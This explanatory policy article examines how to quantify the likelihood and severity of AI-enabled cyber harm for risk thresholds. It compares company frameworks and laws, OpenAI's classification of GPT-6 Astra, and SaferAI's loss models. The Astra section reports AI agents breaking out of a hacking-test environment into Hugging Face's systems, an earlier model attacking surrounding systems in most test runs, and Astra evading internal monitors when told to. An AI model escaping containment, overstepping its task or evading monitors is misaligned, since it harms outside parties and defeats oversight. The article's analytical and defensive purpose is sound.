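# Estimating the likelihood and severity of AI-enabled cyber harm for risk thresholds

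## Risk thresholds and the terms they rest on

A risk threshold is a limit on acceptable risk, stated as a likelihood and a severity of harm. For example, a threshold might require that the likelihood of criminals using a given AI model to cause X dollars of damage through AI-enabled cyberattacks rise by no more than Y percentage points. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example of this form for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose systems. AI-enabled cyberattacks are thefts, break-ins and extortion in which an AI system does part of the attacker's work, such as writing a deceptive email or finding a flaw in a program.

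Even with X set at $1 billion and Y at one, a developer still lacks most of what it needs to apply the limit before releasing a model. The limit needs a period, because the chance of harm in a year differs from the chance over the model's lifetime. Koessler and colleagues suggest twelve months, which fits the business cycle but leaves out harms that take longer to arrive. The limit also needs a territory, and they think that for AI this may have to be the whole world, since attackers can reach any system connected to the internet. Someone must decide whether damage means the ransom alone or also the lost sales, the rebuilding and the losses of the victim's customers. The limit needs a rule of causation as well, such as the legal "but-for" test, under which the model caused the harm if the harm would not have occurred without it. Nobody can estimate the two probabilities that the limit compares,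 one with the model and one without it, until these terms are defined.

### Scenario, likelihood and severity

A common vocabulary for such estimates comes from nuclear safety. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, reduced a risk analysis to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences if it happens? The answers form a triplet (sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ), where sᵢ describes a scenario, pᵢ gives its probability and xᵢ measures the damage. The risk is the whole set of triplets:

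R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

A triplet for cybercrime might consist of a scenario in which a gang encrypts a hospital group's records and demands a ransom, a likelihood of 2% a year, and a severity of $300 million. For events common enough to recur, the likelihood can be expressed as an expected number per year instead of a probability.

Kaplan and Garrick thought it misleading to shorten the definition to "probability times consequence", as people often do, because a rare disaster and a frequent nuisance can have the same product. Summing the product over all outcomes for a year, Σ pᵢxᵢ, gives the expected annual loss in dollars, which can be compared with the price of a safeguard. But the sum does not show how probability is distributed across small and large losses. To show this, an analyst sorts the outcomes by damage and adds up their probabilities from the worst downwards. This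 gives the exceedance probability, the chance that losses in a period exceed a stated amount. Kaplan and Garrick called the plot of this probability against the amount the risk curve.

Two invented distributions of a country's cyber losses over one year show what the average leaves out:

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of no loss | 50% | 89.5% |
| Probability of a $100 million loss | 40% | 10% |
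| Probability of a $200 million loss | 10% | 0 |
| Probability of a $10 billion loss | 0 | 0.5% |
| **Expected annual loss** | **$60 million** | **$60 million** |
| Chance of exceeding $50 million | 50% | 10.5% |
| Chance of exceeding $1 billion | 0 | 0.5% |

Both cases have the same expected annual loss, but five-sixths of case B's comes from a 1-in-200 chance of losing $10 billion in a year. Statisticians call a distribution heavy-tailed when rare, very large losses make up much of the total. A limit on expected annual loss would treat the two cases alike. A limit of one in 1,000 on the chance of losing more than $1 billion would admit A and reject B, while a limit of 20% on the chance of losing more than $50 million would do the reverse.

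So neither case is simply riskier, because their curves cross. Kaplan and Garrick pointed out that ranking such risks also requires a judgement about how bad each size of loss is. Fixing X in the threshold sentence makes that judgement implicitly, because it picks one point on the curve. A loss just under X does not count, and a loss of a hundred times X counts no more than X itself. Koessler and colleagues found that regulators of fatal accidents more often set several pairs of likelihood and severity. This partly solves the problem.

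### Baseline, uplift and marginal risk

Criminals broke into computers long before AI models could help them, so a limit on total risk would count many crimes that would have happened without the model. The baseline is the level of risk without the AI system, or without any useful AI. Uplift is how much the use of AI increases the number of attackers, their activity, their success or the damage they cause. Marginal risk is the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline.

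*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sketches how uplift leads to losses. In its scenario, moderately resourced gangs attack small and medium-sized firms with ransomware, malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gangs use AI to harvest email addresses, generate the malware and write convincing phishing messages, which trick recipients into giving the attackers access. Each step takes less skill and time, so attacks become more frequent and succeed more often. If attempts rise by half, the success rate rises by a quarter and the loss per victim stays the same, total losses grow by a factor of 1.5 × 1.25, or nearly 1.9. A risk model is an explicit chain of this sort, from a source of risk to harm, with a quantity attached to each link.

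The choice of baseline alone can determine whether a model passes a risk threshold. Suppose the yearly chance of a criminal attack costing over $1 billion is 3% in a world without useful AI, 4% with the AI systems already on the market, and 4.6% once a new model is added. If the limit is an increase of one percentage point, the model passes when compared with the existing market (0.6 points) but fails when compared with a world without useful AI (1.6 points).

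Koessler and colleagues leave open which baseline is right, and whether it should include a developer's own earlier models. If it does, five successive releases could each add 0.6 points, pass every time, and together raise the risk by three points. Including competitors' expected releases creates another problem, since each company could justify its own recklessness by predicting that others will be reckless too. Koessler and colleagues are firm that the limit should refer to the absolute increase, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from sharks.

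### Risk, capability and compute thresholds

Because these quantities are hard to estimate, most AI thresholds are based on something else. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model; the European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵. Developers can measure this number easily and forecast it before training starts. But it is also the measure furthest from harm, because it tracks danger only to the extent that more computation makes models more capable and more capable models do more damage. Koessler and colleagues would use it as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

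A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers safeguards, such as the ability to find and exploit a software flaw without human help. Developers measure it with tests, which cost more than counting operations and produce less stable results. Ziosi and colleagues note that small changes in prompting can change the results, and testers may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than its later users will have. Even a perfect test would measure only what the model can do, not the risk it poses.

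Kaplan and Garrick distinguish between hazard and risk. The ocean is a hazard to anyone who crosses it, but the risk is much greater in a rowboat than in a liner. A dangerous capability is likewise a hazard, and the risk it creates depends on how many criminals want to use the model, whether they can get access, and how well their targets defend themselves.

A risk threshold accounts for all of those factors, which makes it the most direct of the measures and the hardest to apply. Koessler and colleagues recommended that companies use risk thresholds mainly to decide where to set their capability thresholds. The merits of this proposal depend on how reliable the risk estimates are.

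### Limits in aviation and nuclear power

Other industries have used numerical limits for decades. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on certifying the systems of large aircraft, limits the average probability of a catastrophic failure to on the order of one in a billion per flight-hour or less. A catastrophic failure is one that causes two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft.

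The International Federation of Airworthiness derives the figure by starting from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours for all systems together, then dividing it among an assumed 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident (10⁻⁷ ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹). Koessler and colleagues report that US rules for rocket launches once set a limit of 30 in a million for each of three dangers (debris, toxic release and blast), then replaced these with one combined limit of 1 in 10,000, roughly their sum. By the same logic, a limit that covers only ransomware should be stricter than one that covers all cybercrime.

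According to Koessler and colleagues, the British nuclear industry treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and as broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000. Between these limits, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing it until the cost of going further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The Health and Safety Executive published guidelines of this kind (HSE, 1988) after the 1986 report of the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor recommended that it set out tolerable levels of risk.

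Industries agree only partly on how much risk is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million per year, in British rules on transporting dangerous substances, to one in 100 billion per year, in Swiss rules for fixed installations and tunnels. A regulator who wanted to borrow a limit for AI would have to choose from a range spanning five orders of magnitude.

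The regulators also do not rely on the numbers alone. The FAA requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept a calculation alone as proof that a failure is extremely improbable. It does not apply the probability requirement to cabin evacuation equipment, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to determine the probability. Instead, it asks for particular design features or demonstrations of reliability.

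Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) is revising its framework. In a consultation document, ONR (2026) proposed replacing "numerical targets" with "risk indicators", a name that suggests a guide to judgement more than a pass mark. The consultation closed on 18 September, and ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) gives December as the expected date of the final text. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), lets inspectors concentrate on the hazard where it is high or where knowledge of the risk is uncertain. An AI regulator who took the same approach would look first at capability. The draft covers only safety. Even in the nuclear industry, which has the most practice with risk limits, the regulator judges deliberate attack under separate security principles.

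### Uncertainty and reacting opponents

An estimate of cyber risk can be uncertain for different reasons, which call for different remedies. One is chance variation, which remains even when the odds are known. If a gang sends 10,000 phishing emails and each has a 1% chance of drawing a click, the gang should expect 100 clicks on average, but 90 or 110 would be unsurprising, and no prior research could predict the exact number.

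Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. Suppose nobody has measured the click rate for emails that a new model writes. It might be 0.5% or 5%, and a decent experiment would narrow the range. Kaplan and Garrick represent this uncertainty by drawing a family of risk curves instead of one, so that an analyst can be, for example, 90% confident that losses above a given size occur no more often than a particular curve shows.

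Deep uncertainty exists when experts do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model or the probabilities to put in it. For example, they may disagree about whether AI that finds software flaws will help attackers more than it helps the defenders who repair them. If one expert's model shows losses falling and another's shows them multiplying, averaging the two results gives an estimate that neither expert believes.

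Kaplan and Garrick would still have used probability here. They argued that when there is too little data, nothing else is left to use, and that two rational people with the same evidence must reach the same figures. For scenarios nobody has thought of, they added a category called "other" and proposed estimating its likelihood from the fact that no such event has happened yet.

The absence of an event is stronger evidence of a low rate when the record is longer. An event with a constant rate of λ per year has a probability of e^(−λT) of not occurring in T years, which is about 5% when λ = 3/T. A thousand reactor-years without an event are therefore strong evidence against any rate above three in a thousand per reactor-year, whereas three years with capable AI models and no event are evidence only against rates above one a year. Even this assumes a constant rate, which is hard to defend while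 the models keep improving. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) concludes that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may produce a very broad plausible range, which is hard to compare with a single limit. Some decision methods don't require an agreed probability, but they give up the simple comparison of an estimate with a limit.

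Unlike failing components, attackers adapt to safeguards. A valve wears out at the same rate whether or not engineers have installed a backup, but a gang that meets a better email filter can switch to stolen passwords. The success rate of attacks before a safeguard is added may therefore be a poor guide to the rate afterwards. Defenders also adapt, with firms repairing flaws and banks blocking suspicious payments, so an estimate that was accurate when a model was released can be too high a year later, or too low if attackers adapted faster.

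One flaw can also affect many victims at once. The FAA tells aircraft designers to look for a similar problem, a common cause that could disable several redundant systems together. In software, thousands of organisations may share the same component. Suppose 1,000 firms each face a 1% chance of a break-in this year. If the break-ins are independent, about ten firms will suffer one, and the chance of more than 30 victims is below one in a million. If all 1,000 run the same vulnerable program, and a break-in at one means a break-in at all, the expected number of victims is still ten, but there is a 1% chance that every firm is hit.

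## Cyber thresholds in company frameworks and in law

AI companies and legislatures generally set cyber thresholds without quantifying the likelihood of harm. A few quantify severity, with figures from $1 billion to hundreds of billions of dollars. Most of the others name an ability, such as finding unknown flaws in well-defended software, and call for safeguards once a model has it.

Many of the company frameworks follow from a 2024 summit in Seoul, where AI developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments and governments took on the goal of defining when a model's risks become severe. In a 2026 paper for the University of California, Berkeley, *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues compared the results. They found no agreed set of thresholds, and gaps in coverage. Six companies that had promised a framework, including Mistral AI and Zhipu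 AI, had not yet published one. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither published nor promised one. Cohere, Naver and Nvidia acknowledged cyber risk but had set no threshold for it.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, April 2025) is the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It has two levels of cyber capability. OpenAI was still applying this version in September 2026.

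A model reaches the High level when it removes the bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It might do this by automating an entire operation against "reasonably hardened" targets (systems set up to resist attack), or by finding and exploiting software flaws that matter in practice.

A model reaches the Critical level if it can build working zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that the software's maker doesn't yet know about, for many hardened critical systems with no human help. It also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets when given only a general goal.

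OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version of its policy, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, had the same dollar figure but no number of casualties.

These figures help OpenAI choose which capabilities to track. OpenAI tracks a capability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, tests can measure it, nobody could produce the same outcome without advanced AI, and the harm would be immediate or impossible to stop once it began. A slow rise in small frauds would probably fail the last condition, however large the yearly total.

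Once OpenAI has chosen to track a capability, its testers check whether a model has it. The company considers likelihood later, when it judges whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. It has not published a numerical threshold for that judgment.

The policy also contains two baselines, one fixed and one that changes as competitors release models. OpenAI decides whether a danger is new by comparing it with what people could do using the tools of about 2021. When its Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, assesses the safeguards for a release, it also considers the risk from other companies' models. If a competitor releases a comparably dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. To do so, it must announce the change, judge that overall risk will not meaningfully increase, and stay more protective than the competitor.

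At the High level, OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing a model. At the Critical level, it also needs them during development, and it must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on version 2, criticises the policy for not specifying how much assurance the safeguards must provide, which makes it a weak commitment. This criticism applies especially to the halt, because OpenAI itself decides whether the safeguards and controls it has specified meet the standard.

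### Severity figures in law

OpenAI uses a much lower severity figure for its legal obligations. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company complies with California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the code of practice under the European Union's AI Act. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. An attack that cost $5 billion would count under this definition but fall far short of severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

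SB 53, as California enacted it in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk in similar terms. It covers a "foreseeable and material" risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. For a cyberattack to qualify, the model must carry it out with no meaningful human oversight, intervention or supervision. An incident could also qualify if the model had evaded the control of its developer or user.

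These conditions exclude much of what criminals do with AI. Suppose a gang uses a model to write ransomware, but gang members choose the victims, and the attack causes $2 billion of damage. People directed the attack, so it would probably fall outside the definition. The espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic reported in November 2025 is a harder case, because AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work, according to Jackson and colleagues. If such a campaign caused enough damage, a court would have to decide whether the people who did the rest of the work were exercising meaningful supervision.

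California's requirement that the harm come from a "single incident" matters too. Jackson and colleagues also describe a criminal who used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month, with demands of up to $500,000. If every victim had paid that maximum, the total would have been $8.5 million, less than 1% of California's $1 billion threshold. To exceed the threshold, the criminal would need more than 2,000 victims paying the maximum, and a court would have to treat all the extortions as one incident.

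The European code, published in July 2025, sets no monetary threshold. Developers who sign it define their own risk tiers based on model capabilities, may add risk estimates, and commit to proceed only if they judge the risk acceptable. OpenAI has three tiers for cyberattacks under the code. The second closely follows the High level in its own framework, and the third repeats that framework's definition of Critical.

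OpenAI also says it estimates the probability and severity of cyber harm and considers both when deciding whether to accept the remaining risk. But none of its tiers includes a probability, and its rules for accepting risk set no maximum. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the company would accept a 1% chance of a $1 billion incident, or only a 0.01% chance.

The thresholds that bear on OpenAI compare as follows:

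| Threshold | Severity | Likelihood | Baseline | Required response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preparedness Framework, High | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars | In words: "significantly" increases existing risks | Tools of about 2021, for choosing what to track | Safeguards before release |
| Preparedness Framework, Critical | As for High | In words: a "meaningful risk" of an unprecedented threat | As for High | Safeguards during development, and a halt until OpenAI has specified them |
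| Frontier Governance Framework | More than 50 deaths or $1 billion in one incident | In words: "foreseeable and material" | None for the overall limit | No release while the remaining risk exceeds an acceptable level |
| SB 53 | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property loss, in one incident | In words: "foreseeable and material" | None | Publish a risk framework and follow it |
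| EU code of practice | No figure | Optional estimates | Left to the developer | Proceed only if the developer judges the risk acceptable |

### Other companies' thresholds in 2024 and 2025

Jackson and colleagues collected other developers' cyber thresholds from texts published in 2024 and 2025. Companies revise these documents, and Anthropic has since moved to a third version of its policy, so the wording reflects the industry's thresholds at the time of the Berkeley analysis.

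| Company text | Severity | Likelihood | Baseline or comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 | "Sophisticated destructive" attacks | None | None named |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | Harm at "severe scale" | "Additional expected harm" | None named |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework | Takeover of a well-protected corporate network, or widespread economic damage from fraud | None | Black-market prices and the time human experts need |
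| Microsoft, Frontier Governance Framework | "Highly disruptive or destructive" attacks | None | None named |
| Amazon, Frontier Model Safety Framework | None | None | Other publicly available research and tools |
| Magic, AGI Readiness Policy 1.0 | Damage to critical infrastructure | A "substantial chance" | An expert attacker's costs without the model |
| xAI, risk framework | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion | None | None named |

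Google DeepMind's wording was the closest to a risk threshold because it referred to expected harm, which combines likelihood with severity, and because "additional" implies a comparison with a baseline. But the company gave no value for the harm and did not specify the baseline. xAI gave a severity figure for attacks on critical infrastructure but no corresponding capability threshold. It relied for the time being on training its models to refuse, and planned to publish further thresholds later.

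The few other numbers concern cost and time. Magic, a start-up that builds coding models, set its threshold at a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's cost of finding zero-days or breaking critical infrastructure. If finding a flaw in a phone costs $500,000, a model that reduces the cost to $50,000 would meet the threshold. Such attacks might then become ten times as common, or hardly more common if something other than money was limiting attackers.

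Meta referred to software flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, on average. The 2023 version of OpenAI's framework proposed treating a model as high-risk if it more than doubled an operator's productivity on important hacking tasks, measured by the time saved. OpenAI later dropped this test, and Jackson and colleagues don't know why. Testers can measure time saved in an experiment, but like any measure of ability, it doesn't by itself give the likelihood of harm.

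### The Berkeley criticisms

Jackson and colleagues make five criticisms of the company thresholds, one of which is that companies focus too narrowly on novel attacks. Their example is Meta's scenario of a model taking over a fully patched corporate network, which in January 2026 they considered improbable but very damaging. Ordinary methods such as phishing could become steadily cheaper and more effective without triggering any threshold.

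Their view of what was improbable was soon outdated, because by September OpenAI had a model that could break into a current web browser unaided. The concern about ordinary crime remains more credible, since a company that tests only for zero-days could fail to notice if its model doubled criminals' income from fraudulent emails. Meta was a partial exception because it also had a threshold for large-scale scams.

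The Berkeley group also objects to yes-or-no cut-offs, which treat a model above the line as dangerous and a model below it as safe. They would prefer to estimate the likelihood of each of a range of outcomes, and propose using Bayesian networks to do so. A company using a risk threshold would still have to either release the model or hold it back, but it would keep information that a capability cut-off discards. If the pass mark on a hacking test is 50%, a model that scores 49% is treated the same as one that scores 5%, although the first may pass after a small improvement in its tools.

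Another problem is vague wording, such as "meaningful", "material", "significant" and "reasonably". Microsoft's text, for instance, referred to "meaningful uplift" for an attacker with little skill. Suppose a model raises such an attacker's success rate from 2% to 4%. One evaluator might call the change meaningful because the rate has doubled, while another might dismiss it because the rate rose by only two percentage points. A company eager to release the model has a reason to choose the second reading.

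Jackson and colleagues find that most frameworks compare a new model with AI that is already available, when they should compare it with what people could do without AI. Risk can then keep growing while each new model looks acceptable. OpenAI avoids this problem when deciding what to track by using a 2021 baseline, but its clause on competitors' models reintroduces the problem.

The last criticism is that companies often leave unclear whether a threshold applies to the model alone or to the model in the hands of a particular user with particular tools. Testers who imagine a novice may underestimate what an expert criminal could do with the same system. OpenAI's Critical level is clearer than most because its test for zero-days specifies a model with tools and without human intervention.

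### How OpenAI classified GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI first used the Critical level in its decision on the model GPT-6 Astra. The decision shows how much a company must rely on judgement when a threshold doesn't include a probability.

Some observers thought OpenAI had reached its Critical threshold before Astra. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI was then treating its newest model, GPT-5.6, as High. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that if this incident was not Critical, the company needed to explain how the threshold worked. Another interviewee thought the threshold might require a more severe class of flaw, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating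 system. Both readings fit OpenAI's definition, which requires exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" systems but doesn't say how many.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that preliminary tests and expert assessments could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, which had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. "Cannot rule out" is a cautious standard of proof because it triggers safeguards before anyone has shown that the model is above the threshold. For example, a company that wanted 95% confidence that a model was below the threshold would have to act on a 6% chance that it was above. OpenAI did not publish a confidence level, so outsiders can't tell how cautious its standard was. A published figure would still have covered only the probability that Astra had the capability, not the probability of harm.

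OpenAI responded with tighter security and monitoring, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported on 18 August that the company had also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. The new monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the models it monitored.

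These measures were not a complete halt, because smaller-scale training continued under stricter controls. Whether they satisfied the written policy depends on whether OpenAI had specified a Critical standard by then, and the policy has no test for that. OpenAI had also expected to update the policy before any model reached the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the rewrite was under way, but two weeks later OpenAI classified Astra using the 2025 definition word for word.

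That classification came on 1 September. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI moved from "cannot rule out" to a finding that Astra met the Critical threshold. The most direct evidence came from attacks on real software in a laboratory. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical report that accompanied the release, experts gave the model a goal, source code and standard research tools, but no suggestions about where to look.

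Astra broke into a browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked the model to adapt its attack to the official version, which took another 12 hours. In a separate test, it went from an ordinary account to full control of a hardened operating system in less than 12 hours.

Other results were less clear. Astra scored perfectly on a public test of building exploits from known flaws, but OpenAI suspected that some of the flaws had appeared in its training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 newer flaws, and Astra found and exploited two previously unknown flaws while taking it. In tests by Irregular, an outside security company, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. However, Astra solved none of the seven hardest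 challenges, and Irregular observed no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

Irregular's finding casts some doubt on whether the model meets a threshold that refers to "many hardened" systems. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's own tests, since the two organisations attacked different targets and may have meant different things by "hardened". OpenAI also treats test results as a lower bound on ability, and on that view the browser and operating system attacks count for more than the failures in Irregular's tests. A stricter reading of the definition could require successes on a wider range of systems.

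*Path to Astra* gives no probability of harm. The system card describes three catastrophic scenarios: an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with multibillion-dollar consequences. For each, OpenAI considered whether Astra would reduce the skill, time, money or effort an attacker needs. It published no likelihood for any of them. The card's account of safeguards summarises a confidential report. Under OpenAI's policy, that report should assess the remaining risk, so the company may have estimates it has not released.

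The published percentages measure how the safeguards performed in tests. OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker made 20 independent attempts, each with an 8.5% chance of success, the chance that at least one would get past Astra's refusals would be 1 − 0.915²⁰, or about 83%. This shows why a refusal rate can't be used as an estimate of risk. The 83% isn't an estimate of the actual risk either, because real attempts are not independent and OpenAI has further filters and monitors behind the refusals.

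OpenAI also built a test of whether a model would attack the surrounding systems when its task was too hard, as the agents had done in July. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of runs and Astra in none. OpenAI later added a caution to the system card that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when testers instruct it to, which weakens one of the safeguards the release depends on.

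The company nevertheless concluded that its safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk of severe harm, and released Astra on 3 September, two days after the designation. It restricted the most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers and planned to extend them to defenders through the Daybreak Blue access programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) noted that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to security.

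OpenAI reports that, with the ordinary safeguards, Astra completed 2.4% of tasks that involved building a demonstration exploit, compared with 92% with Daybreak Blue access. The Critical label cannot reflect this difference, because it describes the model's ability when testers have removed the safeguards.

OpenAI has since changed its procedures further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

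OpenAI's leaders have also proposed industry-wide capability limits, as InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reported on 1 December. Companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards each time a model was about to pass a set level. The main measure, used alongside other tests, would be perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next part of a text. OpenAI did not specify how the limits would be enforced. According to InfoCom, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Perplexity is also a less direct sign of harm than the ability to break into a browser, so a regulator who adopted it would still need separate evidence about cyberattacks.

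## Building a loss estimate from the steps of an attack

SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, has made the fullest public attempt to estimate losses from AI-enabled cyberattacks step by step. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine kinds of cyberattack and estimated how the yearly losses from each would change as AI improved. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explained the general method, which they also intend for risks from biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control.

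### The formula

For each kind of attack, the expected loss is the product of four factors:

Expected annual loss = actors × attempts per actor per year × probability that all steps succeed × damage per successful attack

In an invented example, 100 gangs each make 50 attempts a year, for a total of 5,000. An attack has five steps, and each step has a 0.5 chance of succeeding if the earlier ones succeeded, so 0.5⁵, or 3.1%, of attempts succeed. That gives about 156 successful attacks a year. If each causes a loss of $200,000, the expected annual loss is about $31 million.

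With a useful AI system, the number of gangs in this example grows to 150, each gang makes 60 attempts, and every step succeeds with probability 0.6. About 700 of the 9,000 attempts succeed, causing a loss of about $140 million. The loss is four and a half times as large as before, although no single input rose by more than half.

The result is very sensitive to the step probabilities because an analyst can repeat the same error at every step, and the errors multiply. If one analyst assigns a probability of 0.4 to each of five steps and another assigns 0.6, their estimates of the attack's chance of success are 1.0% and 7.8%, a 7.6-fold difference. With ten steps, the difference would be 58-fold. Splitting an attack into smaller steps makes each probability easier to estimate, but it also compounds any optimism or pessimism shared by all the estimates.

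Each probability should also be conditional on success in the earlier steps. Suppose an attack has five steps. Half the targets are careless firms, where each step works 90% of the time, and half are careful firms, where each step works 10% of the time. The average for each step is 0.5. An expert who uses 0.5 for all five steps gets a success rate of 3.1%, but the true rate is about 30%, with nearly all the successes at careless firms. The correct conditional probabilities are 0.5 for the first step, 0.82 for the second and about 0.9 for the rest, because an attacker who has got through the first step is probably inside a careless firm. Murray and colleagues therefore asked for the probability of each step given success in the previous one. It is unclear whether people can reason this way for nine steps in a row.

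Companies already use a similar calculation, called Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), to decide how much to spend on security. A FAIR analyst estimates how often attackers will target one organisation, how likely an attempt is to get past its defences, and how much the organisation would lose, including later losses such as fines and departing customers. Like SaferAI, the analyst normally uses ranges and simulation instead of single figures. If the 5,000 attempts in the first example were spread evenly across 1,000 firms, an analyst at one firm would estimate five attempts a year and an expected loss of $31,250, a thousandth of the total.

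That analyst has an easier job because she can inspect her own firm's defences and records. SaferAI has to estimate the number of attackers worldwide and the defences of a typical victim. It also has to say how the estimates should change when a new AI model appears. FAIR includes the attacker's skill, but has no rule for raising that estimate when a model does better on a test.

### Choosing the nine scenarios

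Murray and colleagues described each possible attack by its actor, target and method, which they call a vector. They graded the actors on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research institute. The scale runs from hobbyists to the top units of the most capable states. They then removed unrealistic combinations and near-duplicates, and favoured attacks that had often happened before. Four cybersecurity experts helped them refine the list.

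| Attacker | Target | Method | Expected loss with the AI of October 2025, against the baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms and regional banks | Phishing, then altered invoices | Higher (largest relative rise) |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Data-rich organisations such as law firms | Bought passwords, data theft and extortion | Higher |
| One to three people with about $10,000 | Small and medium-sized firms | Phishing for passwords to sell to other criminals | Higher |
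| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, retailers and telecoms companies | Flooding a service with traffic | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Small and medium-sized firms | Ransomware, through a flaw in a web application | Higher |
| About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Large firms | Ransomware, through a flaw in a web application | Lower |
| Leading cyber-capable institution | Regional electricity company | Sabotage of control systems | Higher |
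| Leading cyber-capable institution | Multi-state electricity company | Sabotage of control systems | Higher |
| Top unit of a leading state | Large weapons and aerospace contractor | Theft of designs with malware that rewrites itself | Lower |

The team found uplift in seven of the nine scenarios, but this is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because the team kept only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Adding up the nine also wouldn't give the world's cyber losses. The team often had to narrow a scenario to make the estimates more accurate, and it acknowledges that covering much more of the risk would take many more models. A threshold for all criminal damage would need that wider coverage.

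The team took the steps from ATT&CK, a catalogue of attackers' methods maintained by the American research organisation MITRE. The catalogue groups methods into 14 tactics, such as getting into a network, moving between its computers and copying data out. The team included a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. It decided against drawing a full tree of the routes through a typical network because data is scarce at that level of detail and the experts would have had to answer far too many questions.

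### A baseline for ransomware

The most detailed published example concerns ransomware attacks on firms with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a gang breaks in through a flaw in a public web application, copies the firm's data, encrypts its systems, and demands payment to unlock the systems and keep the data private. In the baseline, attackers have no AI, or only AI too weak to solve the easiest test used in the analysis.

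Nobody publishes a count of such gangs, so the team estimated it by narrowing down a larger group. Ransomware operators let other criminals, known as affiliates, use their software for a share of the ransom. The team assumed there were 700 affiliates, of which 200 were professional gangs of about ten people each. It estimated that 40% of these gangs attack firms of the right size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that do both get in through software flaws. That leaves about ten gangs, with a plausible range of one to 40.

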